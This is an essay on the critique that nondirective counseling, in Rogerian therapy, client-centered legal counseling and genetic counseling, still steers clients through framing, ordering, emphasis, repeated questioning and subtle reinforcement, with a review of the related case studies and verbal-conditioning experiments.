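# The manipulation critique of nondirective counseling: how neutral technique influences clients, and what follows for AI systems

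## What is nondirective counseling, and why do its advocates withhold advice?

Nondirective counseling helps a person reach a decision without advice or interpretation. The counselor listens, supplies information where the setting calls for it, and leaves the choice to the client. The psychologist Carl Rogers developed it for psychotherapy in the 1940s. Genetic counselors, who help families understand inherited conditions and decide about tests and pregnancies, later made it a principle of their profession. In the 1970s, American law teachers developed a version called client-centered counseling, in which the lawyer sets out options and consequences and the client decides. Defenders say that withholding the counselor's opinion protects the client's autonomy, the capacity to decide by one's own values and reasons. Critics, most explicitly the law professor Stephen Ellmann in 1987, reply that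 the counselor still influences the client and hides that influence.

### The professional who recommends

Lawyers who adopted the nondirective approach were reacting against what Dinerstein (1990), in *Client-Centered Counseling*, calls the traditional model. In this older model, the lawyer asks questions to fit the client's problem into a legal category, then delivers something close to a monologue about what the lawyer has done so far, how the law stands and what the client should do. The client still sets the overall goals in principle, but in practice the lawyer recommends a course of action and urges the client to take it.

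Dinerstein favors client-centered work, which could bias his description, but he has evidence that lawyers really thought this way. He cites a 1969 survey by Reed in which most of the civil lawyers who responded believed that clients were generally no help in solving legal problems. Practice manuals of the 1980s reflected a similar attitude. One told lawyers to control the interview because clients ramble. Another advised sending clients copies of the court papers, which they probably would not understand, so that they would at least know the lawyer was doing something.

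According to Jacobs's *People From The Footnotes* (1997), reformers thought that clients came to traditional lawyers as subordinates, felt overwhelmed, and were easily manipulated into doing what the lawyer wanted. The reformers thus saw manipulation as a fault of lawyers who pushed their clients, and Ellmann's complaint was that they had not got rid of it.

### What Rogers's therapist does and avoids

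Rogers published the founding book of nondirective therapy, *Counseling and Psychotherapy*, in 1942, while he was a professor at Ohio State University. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946), a talk he gave that May to the staffs of two psychiatric institutions in Topeka, Kansas, summarizes the method and lists the conditions a counselor must meet. The counselor treats the client as responsible for himself and is willing to let him keep that responsibility. The counselor relies on the client's own drive toward maturity to produce change. The atmosphere is warm and permissive, and any limits apply to behavior, never to feelings, so a child may not break the window but is free to feel like breaking it.

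The counselor's main tool is reflection, which means restating the client's expressed feelings in clearer words, without approval or disapproval. Rogers rules out questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and even reassurance.

Rogers was strict about withholding advice because he believed that clients, given the right atmosphere, find their own way to painful material at a pace that does not cause panic, and reach truer insights than any therapist could give them. He insisted on calling this a discovery. Other therapists, he said, claimed to trust the client but did so only as a mother trusts an adolescent to make his own decisions, provided he takes the directions she approves of. In Rogers's view, an expert who supplies the answer interferes with what cures the client.

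He told the Topeka audience that the process was "predictable": first emotional release, then insight, then new plans and action. For support he pointed to his clinic's case records and to his colleague William Snyder's analysis of a number of cases, which found roughly that sequence. The talk gives no figures and no comparison with clients who received advice, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that people generally have such strong inner resources.

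Rogers saw the danger that critics would later raise. He said client-centered counseling must not become "a subtle way of guiding the client" under the pretense that the client is guiding himself. He admitted to finding "vestiges of subtle directiveness" in cases that he and Snyder had already published, though he thought the school had since dropped them. His remedy was for counselors to hold the accepting attitude sincerely, because technique alone was not enough. He quoted a young minister in training who had learned this through difficult experience. Clients kept asking the minister for a hint about the next step, and the minister wondered whether it was right to leave a person helpless "when you might show him the way out".

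### From the clinic to the law office

Rogers thought his principles applied to many kinds of relationship, and early writers on legal counseling borrowed from him heavily. Dinerstein explains well why the fit is imperfect. A therapist can follow the client's lead and pace. A lawyer's client has an opponent, a judge and usually a deadline, and putting off a decision may amount to making one. In one of Dinerstein's teaching exercises, a client who cannot make up his mind loses the land on which he holds an option. The lawyer also has to report what witnesses, adversaries and possible jurors are likely to think of the client, whereas Rogers's therapist tries to help the client depend less on other people's judgments. The lawyer also knows things the client needs to know, and Rogers himself accepted that professionals outside therapy would probably have to supply more information.

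A therapist who only reflects feelings can at least try to add nothing of their own to the conversation, but a lawyer has to tell the client what the options are and predict how each would turn out.

### The Binder and Price model

David Binder and Susan Price gave lawyers a procedure for doing this in their 1977 textbook, *Legal Interviewing and Counseling: A Client-Centered Approach*. They wrote it for disputes that might go to court, and above all for the basic decision whether to sue. The lawyer first interviews the client to learn the client's goals and the facts, giving only cursory legal advice. After doing research, the lawyer meets the client again for the counseling session, where they reach a decision.

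Suppose the client slipped on a shop's wet floor and hurt her back. The shop's insurer offers $40,000. The lawyer thinks she has a six in ten chance of winning $100,000 at trial and will otherwise get nothing. By Dinerstein's account of the model, the session would go like this:

1. The lawyer sets out the legal alternatives: take the offer, or sue.
2. The lawyer asks whether the client can think of any others. Perhaps she would like to write to the shop's owner herself.
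3. They discuss the good and bad consequences of each alternative. On the legal side the lawyer has to predict the most likely result. The social, psychological and economic consequences count too, such as the strain of testifying, two years without the money, or trouble with a cousin who works at the shop.
4. The lawyer helps the client weigh all this, and the client makes the final decision.

A comment on American lawyers' current rules of professional conduct, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Practical Application of Rules and Research*, reserves some decisions for the client, such as whether to settle a civil case. A traditional lawyer can obey that rule and still argue hard for one answer. Binder and Price, by contrast, were very reluctant to let the lawyer say which alternative the client should pick. Dinerstein calls this the most controversial part of their model.

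### Two arguments, and what each one supports

Advocates of nondirective counseling mainly argue that the right choice is the one most likely to bring the client the greatest satisfaction, and that finding it requires knowing how much the client cares about each consequence. They say lawyers generally cannot know this, and so should leave the decision to the client.

There is a good case for the third step. Kruse (2011), in *Engaged Client-Centered Representation and the Moral Foundations of the Lawyer-Client Relationship*, argues that legal training makes the problem worse. Law students learn to sort a human story into claims, defenses and evidence, and they end up overrating legal rights relative to the other things people care about, like their relationships, their standing in the community and the promises they want to keep. In the invented case above, the lawyer notices that the claim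 is worth more than the offer, but the client may care more about her relationship with her cousin.

This argument shows that the client should decide, but not that the lawyer should keep quiet, since a person can hear a recommendation and turn it down. For silence, Binder and Price need a second, psychological argument. They write that clients are "remarkably sensitive to, and easily swayed by, what they guess their lawyer thinks". A client who learns the lawyer's opinion may adopt it and believe the choice was her own. So they say the lawyer should deliberately convey neutrality and "parry" a first request for an opinion by explaining why the decision belongs to the client.

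The weak spot in this argument is the word "guess". If clients are this good at picking up what the lawyer thinks, they can still find out in other ways when the lawyer declines to say it.

Binder and Price also held that the legal profession's code of ethics supported letting clients decide, and that people more readily accept a decision they have made themselves. Dinerstein accepts most of the model, but he finds the argument from the code of ethics unproven, along with the wider claim that client-centered lawyering gets clients better results. He puts more weight on autonomy and on the general movement toward informed consent in medicine and elsewhere.

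### The exceptions

The ban on advice was never total. Binder and Price divided clients into independent decision-makers and passive ones. The lawyer may give an independent client an opinion if the client asks and the lawyer explains the reasoning in terms of the client's interests as the lawyer understands them. Binder and Price were much more worried about giving opinions to passive clients and to clients the lawyer cannot classify. Their model does not have the lawyer tell clients at the start that they can ask for advice.

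They also named situations in which it may be inappropriate for the client to decide. The client may be truly incapable of deciding, may believe strongly that the lawyer ought to decide, or may have chosen something that would bring "substantial economic, social, or psychological harm in return for very little gain".

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the main argument. To judge that a client stands to gain very little, the lawyer must estimate what the gain is worth to the client, which lawyers supposedly cannot do. Perhaps the extreme cases are easy to spot, and Binder and Price did say only that lawyers "usually" cannot tell. Still, the lawyer is left to decide when the rule applies. The book's more categorical statements may also not be meant literally. Elliott Milstein, a colleague of Dinerstein's, suggested that they were deliberate overstatement, meant to jolt law students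 out of their assumptions about who is in charge.

### How far it spread

Dinerstein cites a 1987 count by the law professor Donald Gifford that found 94 law schools had adopted the book. Jacobs reports that by 1997, people in the field believed that most clinical programs in American law schools, where students represent real clients under supervision, used client-centered counseling as their standard. A successor text by Binder, Price and Paul Bergman came out in 1991, and its publisher, West Academic, now sells a fourth edition. These figures cover only law schools, and Dinerstein, who recommended the model for teaching students, doubted that it described what practicing lawyers do. Jacobs objected that the textbooks treated clients as interchangeable and contained almost nothing about how the lawyer's or client's race affects the conversation.

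### Why genetic counselors adopted it too

Genetic counselors adopted the same rule for different reasons. The geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, two years after the end of the Nazi regime, for what he called "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations". *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (Houtz and Mueller, 2025) explains that American eugenicists had used sterilization, immigration limits and marriage laws to keep people they considered defective from having children. When genetic counseling became a profession, with a first master's program at Sarah Lawrence College in 1969, its members needed to distinguish their work from eugenics, and they did so by leaving decisions to families. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024)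 adds two more motives: a wish to move away from paternalism in medicine generally, and growing recognition of women's reproductive rights.

Reed gave families no orders, but he had hopes about what they would choose. He believed in preventing disability, and he expected that telling prospective parents their risk would affect whether they had children.

German and Swiss law still require nondirective counseling before prenatal tests and before tests that predict disease in healthy people. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (Doheny, Dimond and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central part of genetic counselors' training. But Houtz and Mueller see the profession moving away from it toward psychological and social support, and Eichinger and colleagues note that some newer guidelines omit the term, partly because critics doubt that anyone can be neutral.

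How serious that doubt is depends on why the counselor withholds advice. A genetic counselor who unintentionally reveals a preference is still doing something very different from a state that sterilizes people, so the historical reason for restraint holds even if counselors influence clients a good deal without meaning to. The lawyer's reason is more vulnerable. Binder and Price want lawyers to withhold their opinions to avoid swaying clients, and withholding an opinion fails to achieve this if it sways the client by some other route.

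### Four ways to influence a choice without an opinion

Even if the lawyer follows every step and never tells the client with the injured back what to do, the lawyer still has to describe the trial. "You have a six in ten chance of winning" and "you have a four in ten chance of walking away with nothing" are the same forecast. Describing the same facts in different words is called framing. The lawyer also has to present either the settlement or the trial first. If the order alone changes what the client picks, that is an order effect.

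The option set is the group of alternatives presented to the client, as opposed to all those that exist. If the lawyer mentions only settling and suing, and the client does not think to ask about mediation or a higher counteroffer, she will choose between two options when she could have had four. Finally, selective emphasis means giving some true considerations more time, detail or repetition than others. For example, the lawyer might spend two minutes on the money and fifteen on what cross-examination feels like, and everything he says could be true.

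Any of these may amount to steering, which means changing which option a person is likely to choose, whether or not anyone intends it. The lawyer may have no preference and may never have thought about the order. But before the client can choose, someone has to decide which options to list, how to word and order them, and how long to spend on each, and in a law office that is mostly the lawyer.

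## How can a lawyer who gives no advice still steer the client?

Binder and Price told lawyers to keep their preferences to themselves so that the decision would be the client's own. Ellmann thought this silence was itself harmful. In "Lawyers and Clients" (UCLA Law Review, 1987), he wrote that "manipulation is an integral part of the lawyering Binder and Price recommend". Dinerstein, who answered him three years later, found four charges in the article: the lawyer refuses to give an opinion that the client may need, the lawyer cannot avoid choosing how to frame the alternatives, moral and political questions never come up, and the client has to decide by a single, rationalistic method.

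Ellmann, like Binder and Price, wanted clients to decide for themselves, and he was not defending the traditional lawyer. He also accused radical lawyers, who hoped to argue politics with their clients, of manipulation. He admitted that almost any way of counseling takes some autonomy from the client, but he disagreed with Binder and Price about how to keep that loss as small as possible.

### The opinion the client does not hear

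Ellmann objected to parrying a client's request for an opinion, because the lawyer's view is itself information, possibly very important information. If the woman who slipped on the shop's wet floor hears only that she has a six in ten chance at trial, she doesn't learn that her lawyer, who has watched many people like her on the witness stand, would take the money. Gifford, who adopted the model despite some reservations, similarly argued that a lawyer's opinion draws on intuitions the lawyer never puts into words, so a list of pros and cons leaves them out.

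A lawyer's silence can leave clients without relevant reasons, which reduces their autonomy. It can also change what they choose, since some clients who would have settled after hearing the lawyer's view will otherwise go to trial. Binder and Price worried most about lawyers who overpower their clients, while Ellmann worried more about lawyers who assume that a client cannot hear professional advice without giving in to it.

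Dinerstein considers this the hardest of the four charges. His main answer is that a lawyer cannot take advice back, so once the lawyer has recommended the settlement and the client picks it, it is difficult to know whether she chose freely. He also suspects that lawyers often give advice out of their own need to feel useful. Dinerstein therefore presumes that the client does not need advice, at least early on, whereas Ellmann would have lawyers presume that they should advise any competent client.

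He does give up part of the ban, the rule that independent clients must ask before they can hear an opinion. Clients who can think for themselves don't need that protection, and asking doesn't protect those who can't. He would let the lawyer volunteer an opinion to independent clients, but not right away, because even they may benefit from trying to solve the problem first.

His worry about tainted choices applies to silence too, since clients may act on a guess about the lawyer's opinion. The guess may be wrong, and even if it is right, the client cannot ask for the lawyer's reasons or argue with them. Ellmann's argument seems stronger for clients who ask directly.

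In a comment on Ellmann's article, John Morris wrote that current law students did not strike him as "much of a danger of overwhelming anyone" with their convictions. If he was right, the ban on advice protected clients from a risk that the textbook's main readers hardly posed. Students also found the ban hard to follow. Dinerstein mentions an unpublished study, which Gifford had reported, in which researchers videotaped law students after training in the Binder and Price techniques. Their interviewing had improved significantly, but they gave advice about as often as before.

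The two sides later moved closer together. *Lawyers and Clients* (Ellmann, Dinerstein and colleagues, 2009), a textbook that reuses the title of the 1987 article, stresses both the client's choice and the lawyer's effect on the client.

### Two chapters of bankruptcy

Ellmann's point about framing also applies when the lawyer talks, and American bankruptcy practice shows how much room lawyers have to frame a client's choice. People who cannot pay their debts can usually choose between two procedures. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, they give up some of their property and are released from most debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep more of their property and repay part of what they owe over several years.

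Dinerstein cites a study by Gary Neustadter, who watched bankruptcy lawyers with their clients. One lawyer believed Chapter 13 was better for his clients, and another believed Chapter 7 was. Sullivan, Warren and Westbrook noted in 1988 how easily such lawyers seemed able to move clients toward either chapter. Each has so many technical advantages and disadvantages that it is "a simple matter of emphasis to make one sound much more appealing".

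Congress had noticed the problem, and in 1984 it began requiring bankruptcy lawyers to swear that they had told the client about both chapters. According to Sullivan and colleagues, knowledgeable practitioners treated the requirement as a joke. A lawyer can, after all, mention both chapters, and truthfully swear to it, while spending most of the meeting on the advantages of one.

These lawyers were not followers of Binder and Price, and some of them probably had no interest in neutrality. They also had a financial reason to spend little time on the option of not filing for bankruptcy. So the evidence shows that emphasis can have the same effect as a recommendation when a lawyer wants it to, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident when a lawyer is trying to be fair.

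### Mr. Fisher's land

Dinerstein found accidental framing in his own classroom. In a role-playing exercise he used to teach counseling, a client named Fisher owns five acres with a small shopping center, which brings him a modest income. He wants the twenty acres next door. The owner, Hunter, asked too much for an outright sale, so Fisher bought an option to buy the land within five years, as long as he made a payment by November 1 each year. Last year his bookkeeper mailed the payment late. Hunter sent it back and said the option had ended.

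The land has risen greatly in value since they signed, so Hunter has an obvious motive to back out. Fisher has a reasonably good legal argument that the option survives, and he mainly wants it back.

Dinerstein examined the plans that thirty students wrote over four years for their counseling sessions with Fisher. Twenty-five students organized the session around essentially the same three alternatives: litigate, negotiate with Hunter, or do nothing. Two of the thirty mentioned arbitration or some other formal way to settle the dispute out of court. Only one really explored the business options at the start, and that student sorted them under legal headings.

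Some students then asked Fisher whether he could think of anything else, as Binder and Price recommend. The person playing Fisher had instructions to suggest several ideas, such as buying a smaller piece of the land outright or paying more to keep the option. The students typically wrote these at the top of the page, above their own three ideas, without making clear how the two sets were related. Dinerstein says that in the simulations he observed, both lawyers and clients treated the request for more ideas as a formality.

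Who speaks first matters even if everything ends up written on the same page, because the lawyer's three alternatives are means and Fisher's ideas are ends. Whether a means is any good depends on what Fisher wants from it.

If Fisher wants the old option back on the old terms, he will have to sue, or at least file suit and then negotiate. Hunter canceled the option to get out of the deal or to extract more money, so he is very unlikely to restore it just because a lawyer telephones and asks. If Fisher would settle for paying a higher price, he needs to negotiate, because a court can enforce the old contract or award damages but cannot write the parties a new deal.

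A client who first hears "sue, negotiate or do nothing" reacts to those words before making any of these connections. The role instructions make Fisher afraid of litigation, and he has heard that Hunter is a "tough bird". He may rule out a lawsuit because he dreads testifying, without noticing that he has given up what he came for.

Dinerstein imagines the same client, Fisher, after a conversation that began with his goals. This time Fisher says that he is not crazy about litigation, but that it looks like the only way to get his option back. His fears and the facts are the same, but he may well make the opposite choice, even though the lawyer doesn't tell him what to do in either version.

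Dinerstein counted the plans, but nobody measured what clients chose after either kind of session, and he invented the two Fishers. He admits that he never tested his own version properly and that his students' approval of it is close to meaningless as evidence. He also acknowledges that the legalistic lists may come from inexperience rather than the Binder and Price model, and that he picked a problem with unusually many options. A criminal defendant would probably have fewer.

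Binder and Price considered letting the client speak first but decided against it. They predicted that a client who is asked for ideas at the outset might think "What the hell are you asking me for?" and conclude that the lawyer was incompetent. The worry is reasonable, but their approach risked limiting the client's ideas in order to keep his confidence. They conceded that hearing the lawyer's options first might make the client feel restricted by them. By 1989 Binder had changed his mind, and he told a conference that he now agreed with discussing the client's goals before the lawyer lists any alternatives.

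Dinerstein offers this change, in which the lawyer and client brainstorm about goals before discussing any legal options, as a partial answer to Ellmann's charge about framing. It is only partial because someone still has to decide which of the client's ideas are unrealistic, and Dinerstein expects the lawyer to take the lead.

### Mrs. Jones's plea bargain

Most of Dinerstein's students failed to present Fisher with his own goals at the start. A lawyer who avoids this mistake can still influence the client's choice. Simon's *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy* (1991) describes a client, Mrs. Jones, who had to choose between a plea bargain and a trial. Two lawyers in turn explained the considerations to her without telling her which to choose. After the first conversation, she preferred a trial. The second lawyer covered much the same ground but left the drawbacks of a trial until the end,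 and she took the plea.

The order seems to have mattered, but one case cannot show that it did, because the second conversation also differed from the first in other ways. A different lawyer was speaking, whose stress and tone of voice would have differed, and Mrs. Jones was hearing the risks again after having had time to worry about them. She might have changed her mind whatever the order.

The case weakens the idea that a lawyer protects the client's choice simply by not recommending anything. Both lawyers withheld their recommendations, as Binder and Price would have wished, and the client made a different decision each time. Whichever decision was more truly hers, something other than her values and the facts probably influenced one of them.

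Dinerstein's article came out before Simon's, but in it he replies to the general point. He takes up the accusation that client-centered lawyers do covertly what other lawyers do openly, and are more dangerous because they are less honest with themselves. He agrees that a lawyer cannot be entirely neutral but denies that this makes all lawyers alike. A lawyer who aims at neutrality, knowing that he will never quite reach it, should dominate clients less than one who does not try.

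This answer works well when the influence comes from the lawyer's opinions, since a lawyer can notice a preference and hold it back. It helps less in Mrs. Jones's case, because her lawyers had to mention one set of drawbacks last, and sincerely wanting to be neutral would not have helped them choose which. Simon took the more radical view that lawyers cannot avoid influencing clients and should therefore give their own opinions.

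### Consequences for the client, and for nobody else

Ellmann noticed that almost all the non-legal consequences on Binder and Price's list concern the client's self-interest. A lawyer who works through the list will ask whether a lawsuit would strain the client's marriage or savings, but will have no occasion to ask whether the client is in the right.

One of Dinerstein's examples is a client who owes money but has a complete legal defense because the creditor waited too long to sue. An ordinary list of consequences would include keeping the money and perhaps feeling some embarrassment. The client can go through the whole session without the lawyer asking whether he ought to pay his debts. Leaving out one kind of consideration entirely is the most extreme form of selective emphasis.

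Dinerstein thinks the charge is easy to answer. The lawyer can list moral and political concerns with the other non-legal consequences, and he sees no reason to assume that clients don't want to consider them. He suggests the lawyer ask whether the client has considered the moral consequences of using the defense and sees any moral reasons for or against it. If the client sees no problem, the lawyer might go so far as to say that "one might have the following moral objections to it".

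By this point most clients will know what the lawyer thinks. Dinerstein concedes that the client may well infer the lawyer's view from the fact that the lawyer raised the subject at all, especially after the last remark. He still prefers this to announcing that the plan is immoral and threatening to quit, because a client who reaches a moral conclusion through questions is more likely to have made it his own. But the client may simply have received the same message in a politer form.

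Dinerstein is harder on a similar speech by another law professor, Warren Lehman. Lehman's client is thinking of making a gift now, though he would save tax by waiting. The lawyer says he is afraid of influencing the client unduly and will think no less of him either way, then adds that he would most respect a man who does now what seems right to him now. Lehman thought this kind of honesty could free a client from the pull of the tax savings. Dinerstein points out that the speech leaves no doubt about which choice the lawyer considers the moral one.

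Morris thought a lawyer's deference to the client should depend on what is at stake for the client and for other people. His example is a client who faces criminal charges for domestic violence and is also fighting over custody of the children. Morris would have the lawyer defer to the client's goals in the criminal case, because the client may go to jail and has special constitutional protections, and the possible harm to the public is vague. He would allow less deference in the custody case, where the likely victims are particular children.

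Dinerstein rejects the distinction. He says that many parents would rather spend six months in jail than lose their children for good, and that a parent's going to jail affects the children too. He is probably right that Morris drew the line in the wrong place. But his example also makes it harder to believe that adding morality to a list settles the matter. If the lawyer says nothing about the children, the client may overlook them, and if the lawyer brings them up, a frightened client may take it as an instruction.

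### Deciding by list

Ellmann's remaining objection is that the procedure itself could undercut the autonomy of people who would otherwise choose to decide in some less rational way. Binder and Price's method requires clients to name alternatives, attach consequences to each and weigh them, but some people make important decisions by instinct or by doing what their family thinks best.

The method could also favor some options over others, though Ellmann's charge does not depend on this. It is easier to list a consequence that someone can state in a few words, such as $40,000 now, than a feeling that settling would be a kind of surrender.

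Dinerstein says this troubles him less than it troubles Ellmann. He notes that lawyers do not have to use this method, though the profession's code of ethics gives it some support, and that some method may well be better than none. Many clients also expect the lawyer to run the meeting. At the end of his article he grants that both the Binder and Price model and his own version may be too structured and too rational. His only defense is that teachers have to break a skill into parts to teach it.

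The remark about clients' expectations is not very reassuring, since a client who expects the lawyer to run the meeting is unlikely to notice that there was another way to decide. Still, this is the weakest of the four charges, because a client can sit through the lists and then decide on instinct.

Ellmann made a related objection to the psychological side of the method, in which Binder and Price borrowed Rogers's technique of reflection. People who see a therapist agree, at least implicitly, to have their emotions explored, but few people who see a lawyer do. The lawyer's warmth may also make clients dependent on the lawyer and so less able to choose independently.

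Dinerstein replies that the techniques are simple, that lawyers borrow from many disciplines, and that a lawyer can misuse almost any technique, including a leading question. But he accepts that a lawyer who reflects feelings without real empathy is arguably manipulating the client.

### Asking again

Dinerstein adds a form of control that is not on his list of Ellmann's charges, and says he has seen it both as a lawyer and as a teacher. A lawyer who strongly wants to give advice, but believes he must not, keeps returning to the client's decision and the reasons for it until the client agrees with him. The lawyer insists all along that the choice belongs to the client.

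Students are especially prone to this, in Dinerstein's experience. At first they feel unqualified to decide anything for a client. Then they do the research, form a view of the case, and, if the client chooses differently, take it as a rejection of their judgment. Because the rules keep them from stating a preference, they may try to get the client to reconsider.

Dinerstein does not say how common this is, but he says that evidence that it happens regularly would raise serious questions about whether client-centered counseling is legitimate or practical. He replies that going back over a decision can also be productive if the lawyer is really trying to help the client make it.

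A case that Mark Spiegel handled at a legal aid office in Boston shows how hard it is to tell the difference. In *The Story of Mr. G*, Spiegel (2000) describes a client he calls Marvin Gaynor, who used a wheelchair and had a brain injury from a motorcycle accident. His landlord, the local housing authority, was trying for the second time to evict him from an apartment complex for elderly and disabled people after clashes with his neighbors. At an informal conference, the authority's attorney asked whether he would move if it found him another apartment, and Mr. Gaynor shook his head vigorously.

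After the conference his lawyers asked him why. He said he did not want to move, and when they asked for a reason he shrugged. They asked whether he would take another apartment if he lost, and he said yes. They told him the authority was unlikely to offer one after an eviction, and asked whether that made a difference. He said it did not, because he was not going to lose. They asked permission to discuss the idea with the authority's attorney. He agreed and repeated that he would not move.

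At the next meeting they told him they were not optimistic about the case and brought up the apartment again. He refused again. They asked whether he would at least look at one, and he said he would look but not move. By then he had turned the idea down five times.

In Spiegel's account of these meetings, none of the lawyers told Mr. Gaynor that he ought to move, but they predicted that he would probably lose and kept returning to one alternative. They had good reasons to persist, because he risked losing his home with nothing to replace it, he wanted above all to stay, and they were unsure how much the injury had affected his judgment. Spiegel writes that the case had a happy outcome, as far as he could tell, but reached it by "a troubling route".

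The lawyers sometimes gave Mr. Gaynor new information when they returned to the subject. He had probably not known that the authority was unlikely to rehouse him after an eviction, and he was entitled to reconsider once he did. But the request that he at least look at an apartment told him nothing new. It asked for a smaller concession after he had refused the larger one. Another way to judge such persistence is to imagine that he had said yes at the conference. If the lawyers would then have thanked him and called the authority, instead of asking him just as many times whether he was sure, their questions were pushing him toward one answer rather than checking his reasoning.

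One of Dinerstein's own examples does badly on this test. Ellmann had complained that Binder and Price do not encourage lawyers to have clients re-examine their values, and Dinerstein replies with a simulated session from his clinic. In it, a social services agency has taken a man's children away, partly because he and his wife are out of work and may be unable to support them. The student playing the lawyer asks whether he has thought of applying for welfare, and he says he is too proud. Later he tells her that getting his children back matters more to him than anything in the world, so she brings up welfare again. He refuses again. She asks whether he has considered re-examining his resistance, given what he just said about the children, and he stops to think.

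Dinerstein calls this a "relatively neutral statement of choices". The student used the client's own words, and she may have helped him see a real conflict between two things he cared about. But she went back to the option he had rejected when refusing it was most painful. Dinerstein remarks that she could have asked whether there was another way to get the children back, such as finding a job or getting help that did not hurt the client's pride.

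## What did recordings of nondirective sessions show?

When a lawyer keeps bringing up the same apartment, the record shows it clearly, but smaller reactions are harder to see. If a woman spends an hour telling a counselor about her job, her mother and her marriage, and the counselor leans forward and says "mm-hmm" mainly when the marriage comes up, she will probably say more about the marriage, perhaps without either of them noticing why.

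Psychologists call this reinforcement, which means that a behavior becomes more frequent because of what follows it. In the standard example, a rat presses a bar more often because food drops when it does. If signs of interest work on people in a similar way, a counselor who shows interest after some remarks and not others is changing what the client talks about, and perhaps what the client ends up wanting. Rogers's therapist gives up advice, questions and persuasion but still has to respond somehow, and it is hard to respond to everything in the same way.

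Rogers recorded sessions, which made it possible to check what happened in them. In his 1946 talk, he described playing a first interview to his graduate students right after recording it and agreeing to play them the later ones.

### "Mmm-hmm" after plural nouns

The argument began with an experiment outside therapy. In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, Greenspoon (1955) asked people to say words in no particular order. *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) reports that the experimenter said "mmm-hmm" each time the subject said a plural noun. These subjects said significantly more plural nouns than a control group who did not hear the sound. Greenspoon interviewed everyone briefly afterwards and excluded those who had worked out the connection, so the result seemed to show that people changed what they said without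 knowing it.

The finding mattered to therapists because "mmm-hmm" is about the least directive thing a counselor can say. But it was hard to repeat. According to *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, the psychologist William Verplanck had an introductory laboratory class try, and most of the students failed with every subject they tested. The few who succeeded seemed to be the best-looking and most mature students, those with some prestige. Verplanck took this to mean that the sound worked when the subject cared about how the experimenter reacted.

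That was a casual impression of one class. But if it is right, the effect should be stronger in a counselor's office than in a laboratory, because clients usually have good reason to care what their counselor thinks.

### Did the subjects notice?

Psychologists spent the next decade arguing over whether Greenspoon's subjects had really been unaware. Dulany repeated the experiment in 1961 and questioned the subjects more carefully. Nobody could state the actual rule, which was that the experimenter made the sound after plural nouns. But 34 subjects thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of them said the sound came when they stayed in the same category. Those 11 showed a strong effect, while subjects with no theory did no better than the controls.

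The 11 guessed the wrong rule, but following it would have worked almost as well as following the right one. Someone who hears "mmm-hmm" after "apples" and decides to stick to fruit will probably say "pears" and "plums" next. On Dulany's reading, these people were using the sound as a clue to solve a problem.

Other researchers supported Dulany. Levin, working under the psychologist Charles Spielberger, found that people who reported no awareness in a short interview often did report it in a longer one. But Dixon and a colleague found evidence against Dulany. They gave subjects a complicated color-naming task between trials to keep them too busy to form theories. These subjects changed as much as the others, but the amount of change was no longer related to what they could say about the rule.

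Verplanck thought people's stated reasons didn't always match their behavior. *Verbal concept "mediators" as simple operants* (Verplanck, 1992, reprinting a 1962 paper) describes an experiment in which students sorted picture cards into two piles and announced, before placing each card, the rule they were following. One group heard "right" for announcing the correct rule, wherever they then put the card. Once they had learned it, the experimenters began calling some correct answers wrong. The students still announced the correct rule on about 92 percent of trials but put the card in the correct pile on only about 77 percent. Dixon reports that Dulany later showed this kind of result to be a statistical artifact.

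The dispute matters less for counseling than it did for learning theory. Dulany's subjects tried to work out what the experimenter wanted and then supplied it, which is what Binder and Price feared clients would do with their lawyers. A client who does this consciously is still choosing based on the counselor's reactions, and may be misreading them. If Dixon was right, some clients would also be influenced without being able to say so afterwards, so asking them whether they had decided freely would not reveal the influence.

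### Tapes of Rogers at work

People listing nouns don't care which nouns they say, but clients care a great deal about their problems, so it was important to study real therapy.

*Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy* (Caracena, 1963) discusses Edward Murray's 1956 analysis of the case of Herbert Bryan, which Rogers had published in 1942. Murray classified Rogers's remarks as mildly approving or mildly disapproving and sorted Bryan's by topic. As therapy went on, Bryan talked more about topics that met with approval and less about those that met with disapproval. This was one of the cases in which Rogers had already admitted to being somewhat directive, so the finding was consistent with Rogers's own view of it.

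Caracena did not think Murray had shown reinforcement. Rogers's approving remarks became more frequent and stronger as therapy progressed, so they may only have prompted more talk in the moment. A client who hears "tell me more about that" will usually continue, but may not bring the subject up on his own the next week. Caracena wanted evidence that the same response from the therapist became more effective over time, or that clients began to raise the topic unprompted.

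Caracena studied recordings of 72 early interviews at a university counseling center. He followed the topic of dependency, meaning the client's wish for help, support or guidance. When the therapist took up a remark about dependency, the client tended to keep talking about it, and when the therapist steered away, the client tended to drop it. But neither effect he was looking for grew significantly during the hour, although the trends were in the expected direction. The therapists rarely avoided the subject, so he could not measure the effects of avoidance well.

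Reflection has the same immediate effect. Caracena describes an experiment by Waskow in which the interviewer reflected only the feeling in what people said, only the factual content, or a mixture. People talked more about whatever the interviewer reflected. A counselor who repeats the feeling in a client's complaint about his landlord and leaves out the facts is helping to choose what the client talks about next, even though every word of the reflection came from the client.

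Whether the effect lasts matters more in therapy, which may go on for months, than in legal counseling, where a client may have only one session to decide whether to settle. If the lawyer's small responses keep the client talking about the ordeal of a trial for twenty minutes, they can affect that decision even if she has learned nothing.

In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, analyzed recordings of a single long and successful case that Rogers had treated. Raters judged how much empathy, warmth and directiveness Rogers showed, and Truax compared their ratings with nine classes of client behavior, such as insight. If Rogers had been as even-handed as his theory required, his responses should have been about the same whatever the client had just done. They differed significantly for five of the nine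 classes, and four of those five became more frequent over the course of therapy.

The first result, that Rogers responded selectively in this case, is the stronger one. It concerns only what Rogers did, so Truax did not need a control group to show it. It is also more telling than a single case usually is, because Rogers invented the method and was strict about it. If his warmth varied with what the client said, an ordinary counselor's probably does too.

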